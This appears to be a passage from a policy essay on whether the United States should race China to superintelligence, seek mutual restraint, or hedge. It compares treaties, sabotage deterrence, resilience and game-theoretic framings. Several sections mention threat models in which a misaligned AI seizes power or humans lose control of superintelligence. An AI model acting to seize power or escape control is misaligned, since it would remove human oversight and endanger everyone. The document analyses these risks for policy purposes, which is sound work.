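The case for an entente therefore depends heavily on how often denial provokes a willing rival into racing. With the earlier invented losses of 20 units for misplaced trust and 10 for needless racing, restraint beats racing only when *p*, the probability that China is willing, is above 67%. Suppose that an entente does as well as racing against a defector, but provokes a willing rival into racing only half the time and otherwise causes no loss. Its expected loss is then 5 × *p*, and restraint beats it only when *p* is above 20/25, or 80%. If denial provokes a willing rival every time, the threshold falls back to 67%.

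It also returns to 67% if denial provokes a willing rival only half the time but the coalition slows down behind controls that leak, and so loses 10 units against a defector. This second possibility is a new problem for Amodei, because a coalition that paces itself needs the controls to work. In 2024 leaky controls would have left the coalition in an ordinary race.

### Whether the offer repairs the harm

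The benefits Amodei offers, such as medicine and economic growth, are meant to reduce the damage of denial, and any government would want them. But a willing rival in a security dilemma fears being at another state's mercy, and a share of new medicines doesn't reduce that fear. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China won't agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. Under Amodei's 2024 terms, it would have had to accept second place to receive anything.

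His 2026 version is less demanding, since China could agree to limits on bioweapons or self-improving systems and still compete. Defenders can also argue that denial is compatible with agreement. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the SALT years, yet the two countries signed limits on missiles. By then, however, the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American missile force, so SALT didn't require it to accept inferiority.

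If chip controls must stay whatever China does, Washington also can't trade them for restraint, even though chips are one of the most valuable things it could offer. Salib wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI so that it can win a deal that slows both sides, but the threat works only if Washington would drop it once China complied. Amodei proposes no such exchange in his November essay. A government that shares his view could answer that China would use any chips it got to race. That is reasonable if China is a defector, but if China is willing to restrain itself, the policy takes away its best reason to sign a deal.

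Amodei's language may also make a deal harder. In his letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites research finding that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against common threats. He grants that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound, but would base talks on what both countries stand to lose.

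### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark's critique would hold even if China were known to be a defector. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose massively if either crosses the finish line. He argues that AGI is closer than any method for controlling it, so a coalition that scaled quickly would almost certainly build something it couldn't control. He also thinks an entente "virtually guarantees" that China will race and that both sides will cut corners on safety. He expects the outcome to be closer to lasting totalitarianism than to the "eternal 1991" of democratic dominance that Amodei hoped for.

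If Tegmark is right, being first to superintelligence is no better than being second, so a defector would gain little by cheating. A commenter on his essay pointed out that the crux is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Tegmark replied that even someone much more afraid of dictatorship would be wrong to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. That follows if control is very unlikely without such a plan. But if the chance of control is reasonable, someone who thinks dictatorship is almost certain unless they build AGI could still choose to build it.

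Amodei has since moved closer to Tegmark's position. He no longer wants to scale quickly, and he accepts that AI could advance faster than its makers' ability to control it. But Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, while Tegmark wants to restrict AGI's development and keep it off the market until companies can give quantitative guarantees of safety, as makers of jet engines must.

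In the meantime Tegmark would have every country keep developing "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for particular purposes. He expects China and the United States to adopt safety standards separately, out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, so neither has to trust the other at the start. But this works only if both governments believe that AGI is uncontrollable. A government that thought it had solved the control problem, or didn't believe there was one, would keep pursuing AGI, and the other would again have to worry about misplaced trust. Another commenter noted that controllable AI could help people build the uncontrollable kind.

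### When the offer comes

Under Amodei's 2024 plan, the coalition offers adversaries a bargain after it has gained its advantage. That order works for dealing with a defector, which would accept no deal until it had lost, but it works much worse with a willing rival, which would live under restrictions for years before seeing the benefits. By then the rival may have its own chips and need the coalition's offer less.

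The lead may also be most useful early on. Chhabra described hardware as America's advantage "for the next several years", and said the question was how long the United States and its allies could control the technology before China learned to make it. If this advantage is temporary, so is the bargaining power it brings, unless AI becomes decisive before China catches up. Amodei expects AI to advance that quickly. But faster progress would leave the coalition less time for alignment and give China more reason to act before the advantage becomes permanent.

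In September Amodei wrote that his three steps need not follow strictly in order, so he would now let talks with Beijing begin during the race. Lifland would go further. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Under this plan, Washington would use up some of a six- or seven-month lead before it knew whether China was willing to slow down, and denial would become the fallback.

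## The case for mutual restraint

Lifland wants the United States to pause even before it has a deal with China, but most advocates of mutual restraint want each country to hold back only if the other does too. Their main claim is that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous even for the country that won it.

### What follows from the racers' own assumptions

The case for racing rests on the beliefs that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational enough to know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) don't defend either belief, but argue that anyone who holds both should expect a race to bring a high risk of war, of loss of control, and of dictatorship in the winning country.

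Katzke and Futerman's argument about war requires only a limited Chinese attack, not an all-out nuclear strike. China could attack American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or small nuclear weapons, and gamble that Washington would limit its reply too. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. If China hadn't realised what superintelligence meant, there would be nobody to race. The United States could try to hide its project, but it would probably fail, because the project would need enormous data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. If China thought it could still win, it might not attack, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

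This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build a two-year lead. But the argument depends on Chinese leaders seeing the danger in time, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that they would.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it becomes worse and more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. To get that far ahead of every other country's forces and AI systems, a state would probably need AI capabilities to rise extremely fast, perhaps because AI had taken over AI research. Methods for controlling weaker systems might then stop working before anyone could replace them. The claim about severity is close to true by definition, but the claim about likelihood is a guess about how AI will develop. A leader could also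 pull ahead gradually, although Katzke and Futerman think rivals would then have time to intervene or catch up.

If the United States won the race and kept control, the company, official or agency in charge of the system would be stronger than both China and the rest of the American state. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), an adaptation of the paper, adds that Congress could hardly oversee such an agency and courts could hardly enforce rulings against it. Racing makes this worse because it requires speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public debate.

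### Dangers that alignment wouldn't remove

Rendall and colleagues also warn of three risks in a race, but their list includes losing it, along with war and loss of control. They worry that a state falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, a decision the Soviet "dead hand" system partly automated. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, both sides could also enter a war expecting to win.

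In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI*, two of the three authors described five ways that AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). A misaligned AI could seize power, or a person could use an obedient AI to seize it. A state could start a war to stop a rival's AI project. Many smaller disruptions could add up until societies collapsed, or people could gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they no longer governed themselves. Better alignment directly prevents only the first. Preventing the others depends largely on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however fast AI improves.

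Supporters of racing reply that researchers learn most from the most capable systems, so a country that slows AI development also slows safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly true, but point out that much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous. Finding a danger is of little use if the developer is under too much pressure to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also calculate that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before it is replaced.

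That doesn't necessarily halve the amount of safety work, because better AI systems could speed up the research too. But a government in a close race would want to use those systems mainly to get further ahead.

### Losing to a rival or losing control

Advocates of racing warn that a Chinese victory could be permanent. Many advocates of restraint reply that people might survive such a victory but not a loss of control of AI. Rendall and colleagues say that loss of control could be "far worse" than defeat or even a war that might turn nuclear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest in a note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, though they leave this out of their main argument.

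Leaders may not rank the dangers this way. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Wang had published his "AI War" advertisement only two months earlier.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might take that gamble. Suppose the United States believes there is a 10% chance it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders think Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control, they will build superintelligence, because a 10% risk of disaster is better than 20%.

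Judging loss of control to be worse than domination can reverse the decision. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, it then faces a 2% risk of loss of control and an 18% risk of domination. Holding back is the better choice if loss of control is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. The physicist Arthur Compton took a much more extreme view when Manhattan Project scientists considered whether an atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take any chance of ending humanity.

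Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't depend on Compton's view. If an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to 5%, the United States would be safer holding back even if its leaders thought domination was as bad as extinction. The example leaves out the risks of war and dictatorship at home, which would make building superintelligence look worse. So the case for an agreement depends more on how much it would change China's behavior than on how leaders rank the two disasters.

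### Unilateral and conditional restraint

Under unilateral restraint, which few people propose, a country holds back regardless of what its rival does. Under conditional restraint, it holds back only while it has good reason to think its rival is doing the same. Katzke and Futerman think states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint to a race but should race if the other does.

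Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They don't think any rival is, and they argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to start racing. This argument comes closer to unilateral restraint, since a government could hold back before it had an agreement. They thought this was possible in mid-2025 because no real race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models.

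That evidence is weaker now that Trump speaks of AI as a race to be won. But Rendall and colleagues still think it far from clear that the United States and China are racing, partly because Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. If that is right, showing restraint first would be less risky for the United States than stopping in the middle of a race, and it could start again if China took advantage.

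Rendall and colleagues also want the United States to do some things without waiting for China. It could research alignment and share the results, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing makes sense even if the rival is a defector. The risk is that a defector with better alignment methods might feel safer about racing. But sharing would signal good intentions without giving up a lead.

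### What the proposals would do about a cheater

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement is one sentence long and has no provision for a government that breaks the ban.

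Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, made a more specific proposal in his essay *Close the Gates*. He would limit the computation anyone may use to train or run a system, in order to bar general-purpose AI that surpasses humans. A cheater would need large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments could look for them.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted a treaty that would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. They admit that it would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the United States' technological lead, and would risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They think the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but that advances in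 AI could weaken it and that the political will to adopt it doesn't yet exist.

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes Plan A, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies while others checked its compliance, and companies would publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers" and wanted to avoid AI's risks so that people could enjoy its benefits.

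Plan A has the most detailed answer to cheating. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since signing. Some new data centres would have kill switches under the rival's control, and others would be in third countries where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. A government that broke the agreement would lose much of the advantage it had hoped to keep.

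The plan also lets AI development continue slowly, so a secret project would have to overtake legal projects that have far more chips. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's comparison with cutting nuclear arsenals to zero. That comparison applies more strongly to a complete halt, because a cheater would then have no legal competitors to overtake.

Advocates of restraint disagree about how much punishment an agreement needs. Katzke and Futerman think it would need little, because leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to cheat unless they thought the other side was cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong, and might have to respond even to small violations. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but admit that there are few concrete proposals. Katzke and Futerman in effect assume a willing rival, so their argument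 is much weaker for a government whose leader, like Trump, calls the danger "a hoax".

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that inspections can show whether a country has broken its promises but can't give it a reason to keep them. Leaders, technology and the balance of power will all change over a decade. He also notes that, according to the plan's own assessment, many of the necessary inspection systems don't exist yet. Plan A does give governments a reason to comply, since they would lose their computers if they didn't, but that reason lasts only while they need those computers to build superintelligence.

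### If superintelligence no longer needs large data centres

The hardest problem for all of these agreements is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computing power. If this continues, a country might eventually build superintelligence with ordinary hardware that inspectors couldn't find. A government might also hide a large project from inspectors.

Katzke and Futerman reply that inspections don't have to be perfect. The more dangerous a race would be, the less confidence each side needs that the other is complying. In the earlier example, if the loss from needless racing rises from 10 units to 40, the break-even trust falls from 67% to 33%. This argument works well if inspections sometimes miss violations, but less well if they can no longer find any. Katzke and Futerman concede in a note that much better algorithms, or training spread across many sites,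 would make an agreement harder to monitor.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the most advanced AI may continue to need large data centres, which are fairly easy to monitor. But they are less optimistic when they discuss a proposal for states to threaten to sabotage each other's superintelligence projects. They argue that such threats could delay AI but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. An agreement that depends on inspecting data centres has the same limitation.

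Together with Rendall, they later accepted that superintelligence will probably be possible on widely available hardware in the long run. The three think steering AI development, for example by favouring technologies that help defenders more than attackers, may be more feasible than limiting its capabilities. They also support joint research on alignment, which could succeed even if an attempt to limit capabilities failed.

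Scher and colleagues would instead prohibit the dangerous research itself. That is harder to enforce than a limit on computing power, because a few researchers with a new idea are much less visible than a data centre. Plan A, by contrast, makes research public so that no country can keep a breakthrough secret. But if someone found a way to build superintelligence cheaply, publishing it would give the method to everyone, including governments that never joined the agreement.

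The remaining defence is that a temporary agreement could last long enough for researchers to solve alignment. That is plausible if ten more years would make a large difference, as Lifland's preference for a long slowdown implies they would. But if alignment were still unsolved when the controls stopped working, many more governments and companies might be able to build superintelligence than can today.

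## Strategies meant to hold up either way

Mutual restraint works only with a rival that will keep its word, and racing makes most sense against one that won't. Some strategists would rather not rely on either. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), a report for the American think tank RAND, compares six kinds of strategy and ends with several "no-regret" steps, meaning measures worth taking whichever strategy a government prefers. The term slightly overstates the case, because even an inexpensive precaution takes some resources and may alarm a rival.

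A government that wants to hedge could make its AI industry hard to attack, threaten to sabotage a rival that gets too far ahead, make small concessions and wait for the rival to respond, or prepare the means to slow down without yet deciding to. Not all of these hedges are compatible.

### Making an attack pointless

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think the race is dangerous largely because governments expect the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and lasting. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these appear, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave later leaders as many options as possible.

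The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower hid and hardened enough nuclear weapons to survive a first strike and hit back, so neither had much to gain by striking. Mueller describes what this might mean for AI in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state could intercept attacks, conceal its facilities, harden them, or spread its computing power, some of it among allies, so that no single loss would cripple it. It would have to protect data centres from missiles, software from hackers, and researchers from assassination or bribery.

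If China is a defector, Rideout gives it less reason to attack, and the countermeasures are supposed to make it possible to survive coming second. James Fearon supports the claim about countermeasures in a chapter of the same volume. He argues that an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at nearly the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could meanwhile add decoys or cut its command systems off from outside networks. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no hostile navy could hunt them. But he thinks that improvements in first-strike weapons too small to let either side count on a clean victory could still make a crisis more dangerous.

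Rideout depends on defenders having time. Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that major economies and militaries would then need more than a few years to absorb it. If AI systems began to improve themselves within months, as Amodei fears, a rival's new weapons might arrive faster than anyone could counter them. Rideout is therefore weakest in the case that worries Aschenbrenner most. It also does little about loss of control, since protecting a data centre from attack doesn't help if the danger is the system running inside it.

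A willing China would have little to fear from better-protected American computers. Mueller notes that most measures that protect an AI industry add little offensive power, which makes them unusually attractive. The countermeasures are harder to judge. Defences against drone swarms threaten nobody, but a much better missile shield would weaken China's nuclear deterrent, and Beijing might then arm in response. Because Rideout places no limit on American development, a willing China would still have no reason to limit its own. Both countries would be safer from each other but no less likely to lose control of the AI they built.

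The costs would arise whatever China intends. Companies would have to duplicate facilities and put up with slower, more cumbersome security, and an attacker could still look for whatever they had left unprotected. Most of the American AI industry is private, and firms that see no danger may refuse to pay. Mueller also thinks that Chinese leaders might never want to attack, and might prefer to follow closely, steal the results and put them to use faster than the Americans. In that case the United States would have paid for missile defences it didn't need, though the precautions against spies would still have been worth having. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as part of competing well rather than a hindrance to it. If that is right, some of the spending would pay for itself even without a rival.

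### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also borrowed from the Cold War in 2025, but they would have each side threaten the other's AI projects. They assume that no major power would stand by while a rival approached superintelligence, because a rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else and one that lost control would endanger everyone. A state that bids for dominance should therefore expect sabotage, which should deter it from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. Sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre.

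In theory, this plan is close to an ideal hedge. A defector would hold back out of fear, so nobody would have to trust it. A willing rival would get the assurance it most needs, because it could do to American data centres whatever the United States could do to the rival's. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the plan, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that promises can't provide this assurance. They point out that American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

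The critics mostly doubt that the threat would deter anyone. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney observe that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everybody knows when a nuclear attack has happened, while AI progress has no such line. In *Refining MAIM*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, concluded that the plan as it stands doesn't meet the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond.

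In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He doubts that any spy agency would know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. He also thinks the threat of attack might persuade a defector to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could then block the attack.

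Hendrycks and Khoja name an event to watch for, an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research as opposed to today's AI-assisted research. They think it is the most plausible path to dominance. It could serve as a red line if outsiders could detect it. But companies hand over research to AI gradually, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside a lab how much human direction remained.

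Both slow and sudden progress make the problem worse. If AI advances over months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, although an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms might surprise it. Mazarr expects gradual and uneven progress, and he thinks this leaves no single moment at which an attack would make sense. So a state would have time to respond to slow progress but no obvious moment to act, and a sudden jump that created such a moment might leave it no time.

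The threat of retaliation might not restrain a state that was behind, either. Mueller compares the exchange to chess. A state losing the AI race might trade its rook for the opponent's queen, so a threat to damage its AI industry in return wouldn't deter it. Covert sabotage is even harder to deter, because the attacker may expect to get away with it. Under this doctrine, an incident like the Hugging Face break-in could also look like the start of a foreign sabotage campaign.

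The doctrine would burden a government even if nobody ever carried out the threat. AI Safety Newsletter lists clear escalation protocols, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built far from cities among the requirements for stability. The country would also have to leave its AI industry open to attack, which is the reverse of what Rideout recommends. Mueller doubts that Washington could easily do this even if it wanted to, because the industry is large and redundant and many companies own it. With a willing rival, the doctrine would create a standing threat of war over ambiguous evidence, which Mazarr and his RAND colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

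Hendrycks and his co-authors are more convincing about what a frightened state might do than about what a sensible state should rely on. Katzke and Futerman predicted much the same behavior from a China that was losing the race, and gave this as a reason not to race. A version of the threat might work better as part of an agreement. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, breaking the agreement would trigger the threat, and each side would know in advance which computers it stood to lose. But only a government that was already willing to cooperate would sign such an agreement.

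### Small steps that invite an answer

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a gentler hedge in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), when Americans knew about as little of Soviet intentions as they now know of Chinese ones. Under his strategy, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction (GRIT), one state announces a small concession, invites the other to answer with something of its own choosing, and carries out the concession on schedule without waiting for a promise. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state resists that move and can try again later. The state keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout, so no single step exposes it to disaster.

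Advocates of the method often point to June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. Both superpowers had just been through the Cuban missile crisis and had reasons of their own to want a treaty, so it is hard to say how much the announcement contributed.

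Mazarr proposes a similar approach for AI, in which the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI industries. Washington could write this into its doctrine, be open about its posture, and use new AI capabilities with restraint so that it doesn't look bent on subjugating others. He admits that such promises would achieve little by themselves while the two countries trust each other so little. He sees them as a base for further steps, such as working together against AI-assisted bioweapons, and he combines them with resilience, better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. Lifland's proposal that the United States pause first and then negotiate follows the same logic but starts with a very large step.

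Small steps limit the loss if the rival is a defector, but they reveal little because a defector can take them too. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a willing rival would match a minor concession nine times in ten and a defector seven times in ten. One match would raise a 50% estimate of the rival's willingness to only about 56%. Three matches in a row would raise it to about 68% if each were separate evidence, which they probably wouldn't be. A patient defector would match every minor step and cheat when the stakes were high. The sequence therefore has to reach steps that would hurt a defector, such as admitting inspectors to data centres, before either side relies heavily on the other's cooperation.

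Some steps in AI are also hard to take back. A government can tighten a chip rule again after loosening it, but it can't recall the chips that companies shipped in the meantime. Published alignment research can't be taken back either. A company that postpones a training run for three months can still start it later, but it will have lost those months if its rival kept going. Osgood's method suits concessions that a state could reverse, so pledges and short delays are better opening moves than hardware sales.

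With a willing rival, reciprocal steps offer a route towards limits on AI itself, which neither Rideout nor sabotage does. But Mueller warns that a state's reputation changes slowly and that foreign observers tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. Racing hard may make reassurance more difficult, he writes, but restraint won't necessarily change a rival's impressions very much. Several rounds of concessions could easily take years, and the two governments may not have that long if Amodei's warnings about AI agents are right.

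### Building the brake first

A government can also develop the ability to slow down before deciding whether to do so. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools for automated AI research, but didn't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, 2026).

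They reason that no company or country can slow frontier AI development alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that agree a slowdown may soon be necessary but cannot risk slowing down by themselves. The signatories wanted society to have "the option to buy time", a phrase the blogger Manton Reece (2026) singled out. Washington could already delay particular American models. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But those powers gave the government no comparable control over Chinese labs, and without it any general slowdown would be unilateral.

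The United States loses little by preparing a way to slow or stop AI development, even if China would break an agreement, because American companies keep working at their usual speed until someone decides to slow them. China might refuse to help develop the tools, which would give Washington some evidence of its intentions. It might also take part and learn where the monitoring was weakest.

The gain is larger if China is willing, because verification tools would reduce the mistrust that can keep two willing governments racing. The two sides could also act within weeks of deciding to, rather than possibly spending a year or more negotiating inspections. The drawback is that everyone continues at full speed in the meantime, so if automated research takes off before the tools are ready, the preparation will have achieved nothing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz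 strongly endorsed the employees' letter and would have gone further.

A leader who has the option may not use it. A tested way of slowing both countries would have addressed Trump's objection in September that the United States had to stay ahead of China, but not his belief that the danger was a hoax.

### A minimum that survives rivalry

Some Chinese scholars are also looking for arrangements that don't require the two countries to become friends. In September 2026, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank in Beijing, proposed a minimum framework for AI that could survive continued rivalry. In a collection by Xiao, Lu and colleagues, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that if the two governments treat AI only as a contest, they may miss one of the few areas where they can still cooperate.

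Even a defector might keep to a minimum framework, because a state racing as hard as it can still doesn't want to mistake an accident for an attack or see terrorists design a pathogen. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is one such arrangement. A willing rival would also keep to a minimum framework, and might learn something from how the other side behaved. But because both kinds of rival might comply, compliance would be weak evidence of which one a government faced.

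The other limitation is that any agreement both sides can accept during a race is unlikely to slow it. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong quoted by Asia Times before the September talks, expected at most "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", because Washington wouldn't give way on the technology access and export controls that China cares about.

In their chapter of the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that rivals could manage something more ambitious. They think limits on AI itself are hopeless, because inspectors would learn too many military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and large markets. The cartel would make each side's weapons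 easier for the other to see and keep later limits possible. But the race to build more capable general systems would continue, because those systems would count as civilian until somebody put them to military use.

### How a rival might read a hedge

The usual objection to hedging is that it fails with both kinds of rival, because one willing to cooperate sees hostility and a defector sees weakness. Washington's case-by-case approval of H200 chip sales to China is a partial example. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see the approvals as a compromise, not a softening, by a government equally reluctant to lose the Chinese market and to let China have a stable supply of computing power. Amodei wants the sales stopped. Mixed policies can displease people at both ends, but this one came partly from commercial pressure, and a deliberate hedge with a public explanation might do better.

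American offers to talk have fared no better with some Chinese commentators, who took them as a sign of weakness. Chen called Trump's overture a tactical manoeuvre to gain as much as possible politically while giving up as little as possible. Neither reading depends on the details of what Washington offered.

The objection applies to some hedges more than others. A state looks weak when it gives something up and hostile when it gains the power to hurt someone. Rideout gives up nothing, and most resilience measures don't provide that power. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post about Rideout, nevertheless argues that Beijing could see hardened facilities as preparation for a breakout. That is possible, particularly if Washington were also promising to dominate the technology. Mueller advises the leader in a race not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces,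 and speeches about winning may well alarm Beijing more than reinforced data centres.

Threatened sabotage does worst on this test. It is openly hostile, and a government that failed to act when a rival crossed a red line would also look weak. A defector could also use precise red lines to work out how far it can safely go. Reciprocal steps risk looking weak, but they are small enough to limit what a defector can gain from that, and the greater harm to an American president would probably come from accusations of weakness at home. Preparing a brake signals little hostility or weakness, which is one reason to start early.

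A misreading also does no harm unless it changes what the rival does. If a willing rival already races nine times in ten without an agreement, as in the earlier invented example, an alarming hedge can't make its behaviour much worse. The danger grows once the two sides begin to negotiate limits, because many precautions against a failed agreement look like preparations to break it. For example, a government might build spare data centres in case talks collapse, but a government planning to cheat would need them too.

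Concealment causes the most trouble here. Mueller and Mazarr both include hiding parts of the AI industry among the ways to protect it, which makes sense if the only concern is attack. But foreign inspectors can't count hidden data centres, and any later agreement to slow down would depend on counting them. Hardened buildings and duplicate facilities also protect against a strike, and a government can build both in full view.

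## Which game the two states are playing

When two governments each choose whether to race or hold back, four outcomes are possible. Both may hold back, both may race, or either may race while the other holds back. The mistakes a government can make depend on how it and its rival rank these outcomes. The rankings that come up most often in arguments about AI are the ones game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken.

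In all three games, each government prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race and would always rather see its rival hold back. The tables below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the rank for "you" first and the rival's second.

### Three ways to rank the outcomes

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government most wants to race while the rival holds back, and least wants the reverse.

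| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is the best reply whatever the rival does. A government that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, persuaded colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

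Trusting the rival is never the best reply in this game, because a rival with the same preferences gains by cheating. Racing can't be needless, since that rival would not have kept an agreement. The two governments can still do better than racing, but only if inspections and penalties reduce the gain from cheating.

The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, retold in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026). In the parable, hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone.

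| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| You race | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, each government does best by matching the other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Some writers call this game a trust dilemma, because the right choice depends on what each government believes about the other. A government that misjudges its rival may race when the rival would have shown restraint, or show restraint when the rival is racing.

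Babic and Wong explain the game of chicken using the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses.

| Chicken | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| You race | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, a government that finds its rival racing should let it win, since yielding gives 2 and matching gives 1. Misplaced trust is bad, but racing a determined rival is worse. Each government also gains by convincing the other that it will never yield, which makes threats easy to make and bluffs dangerous.

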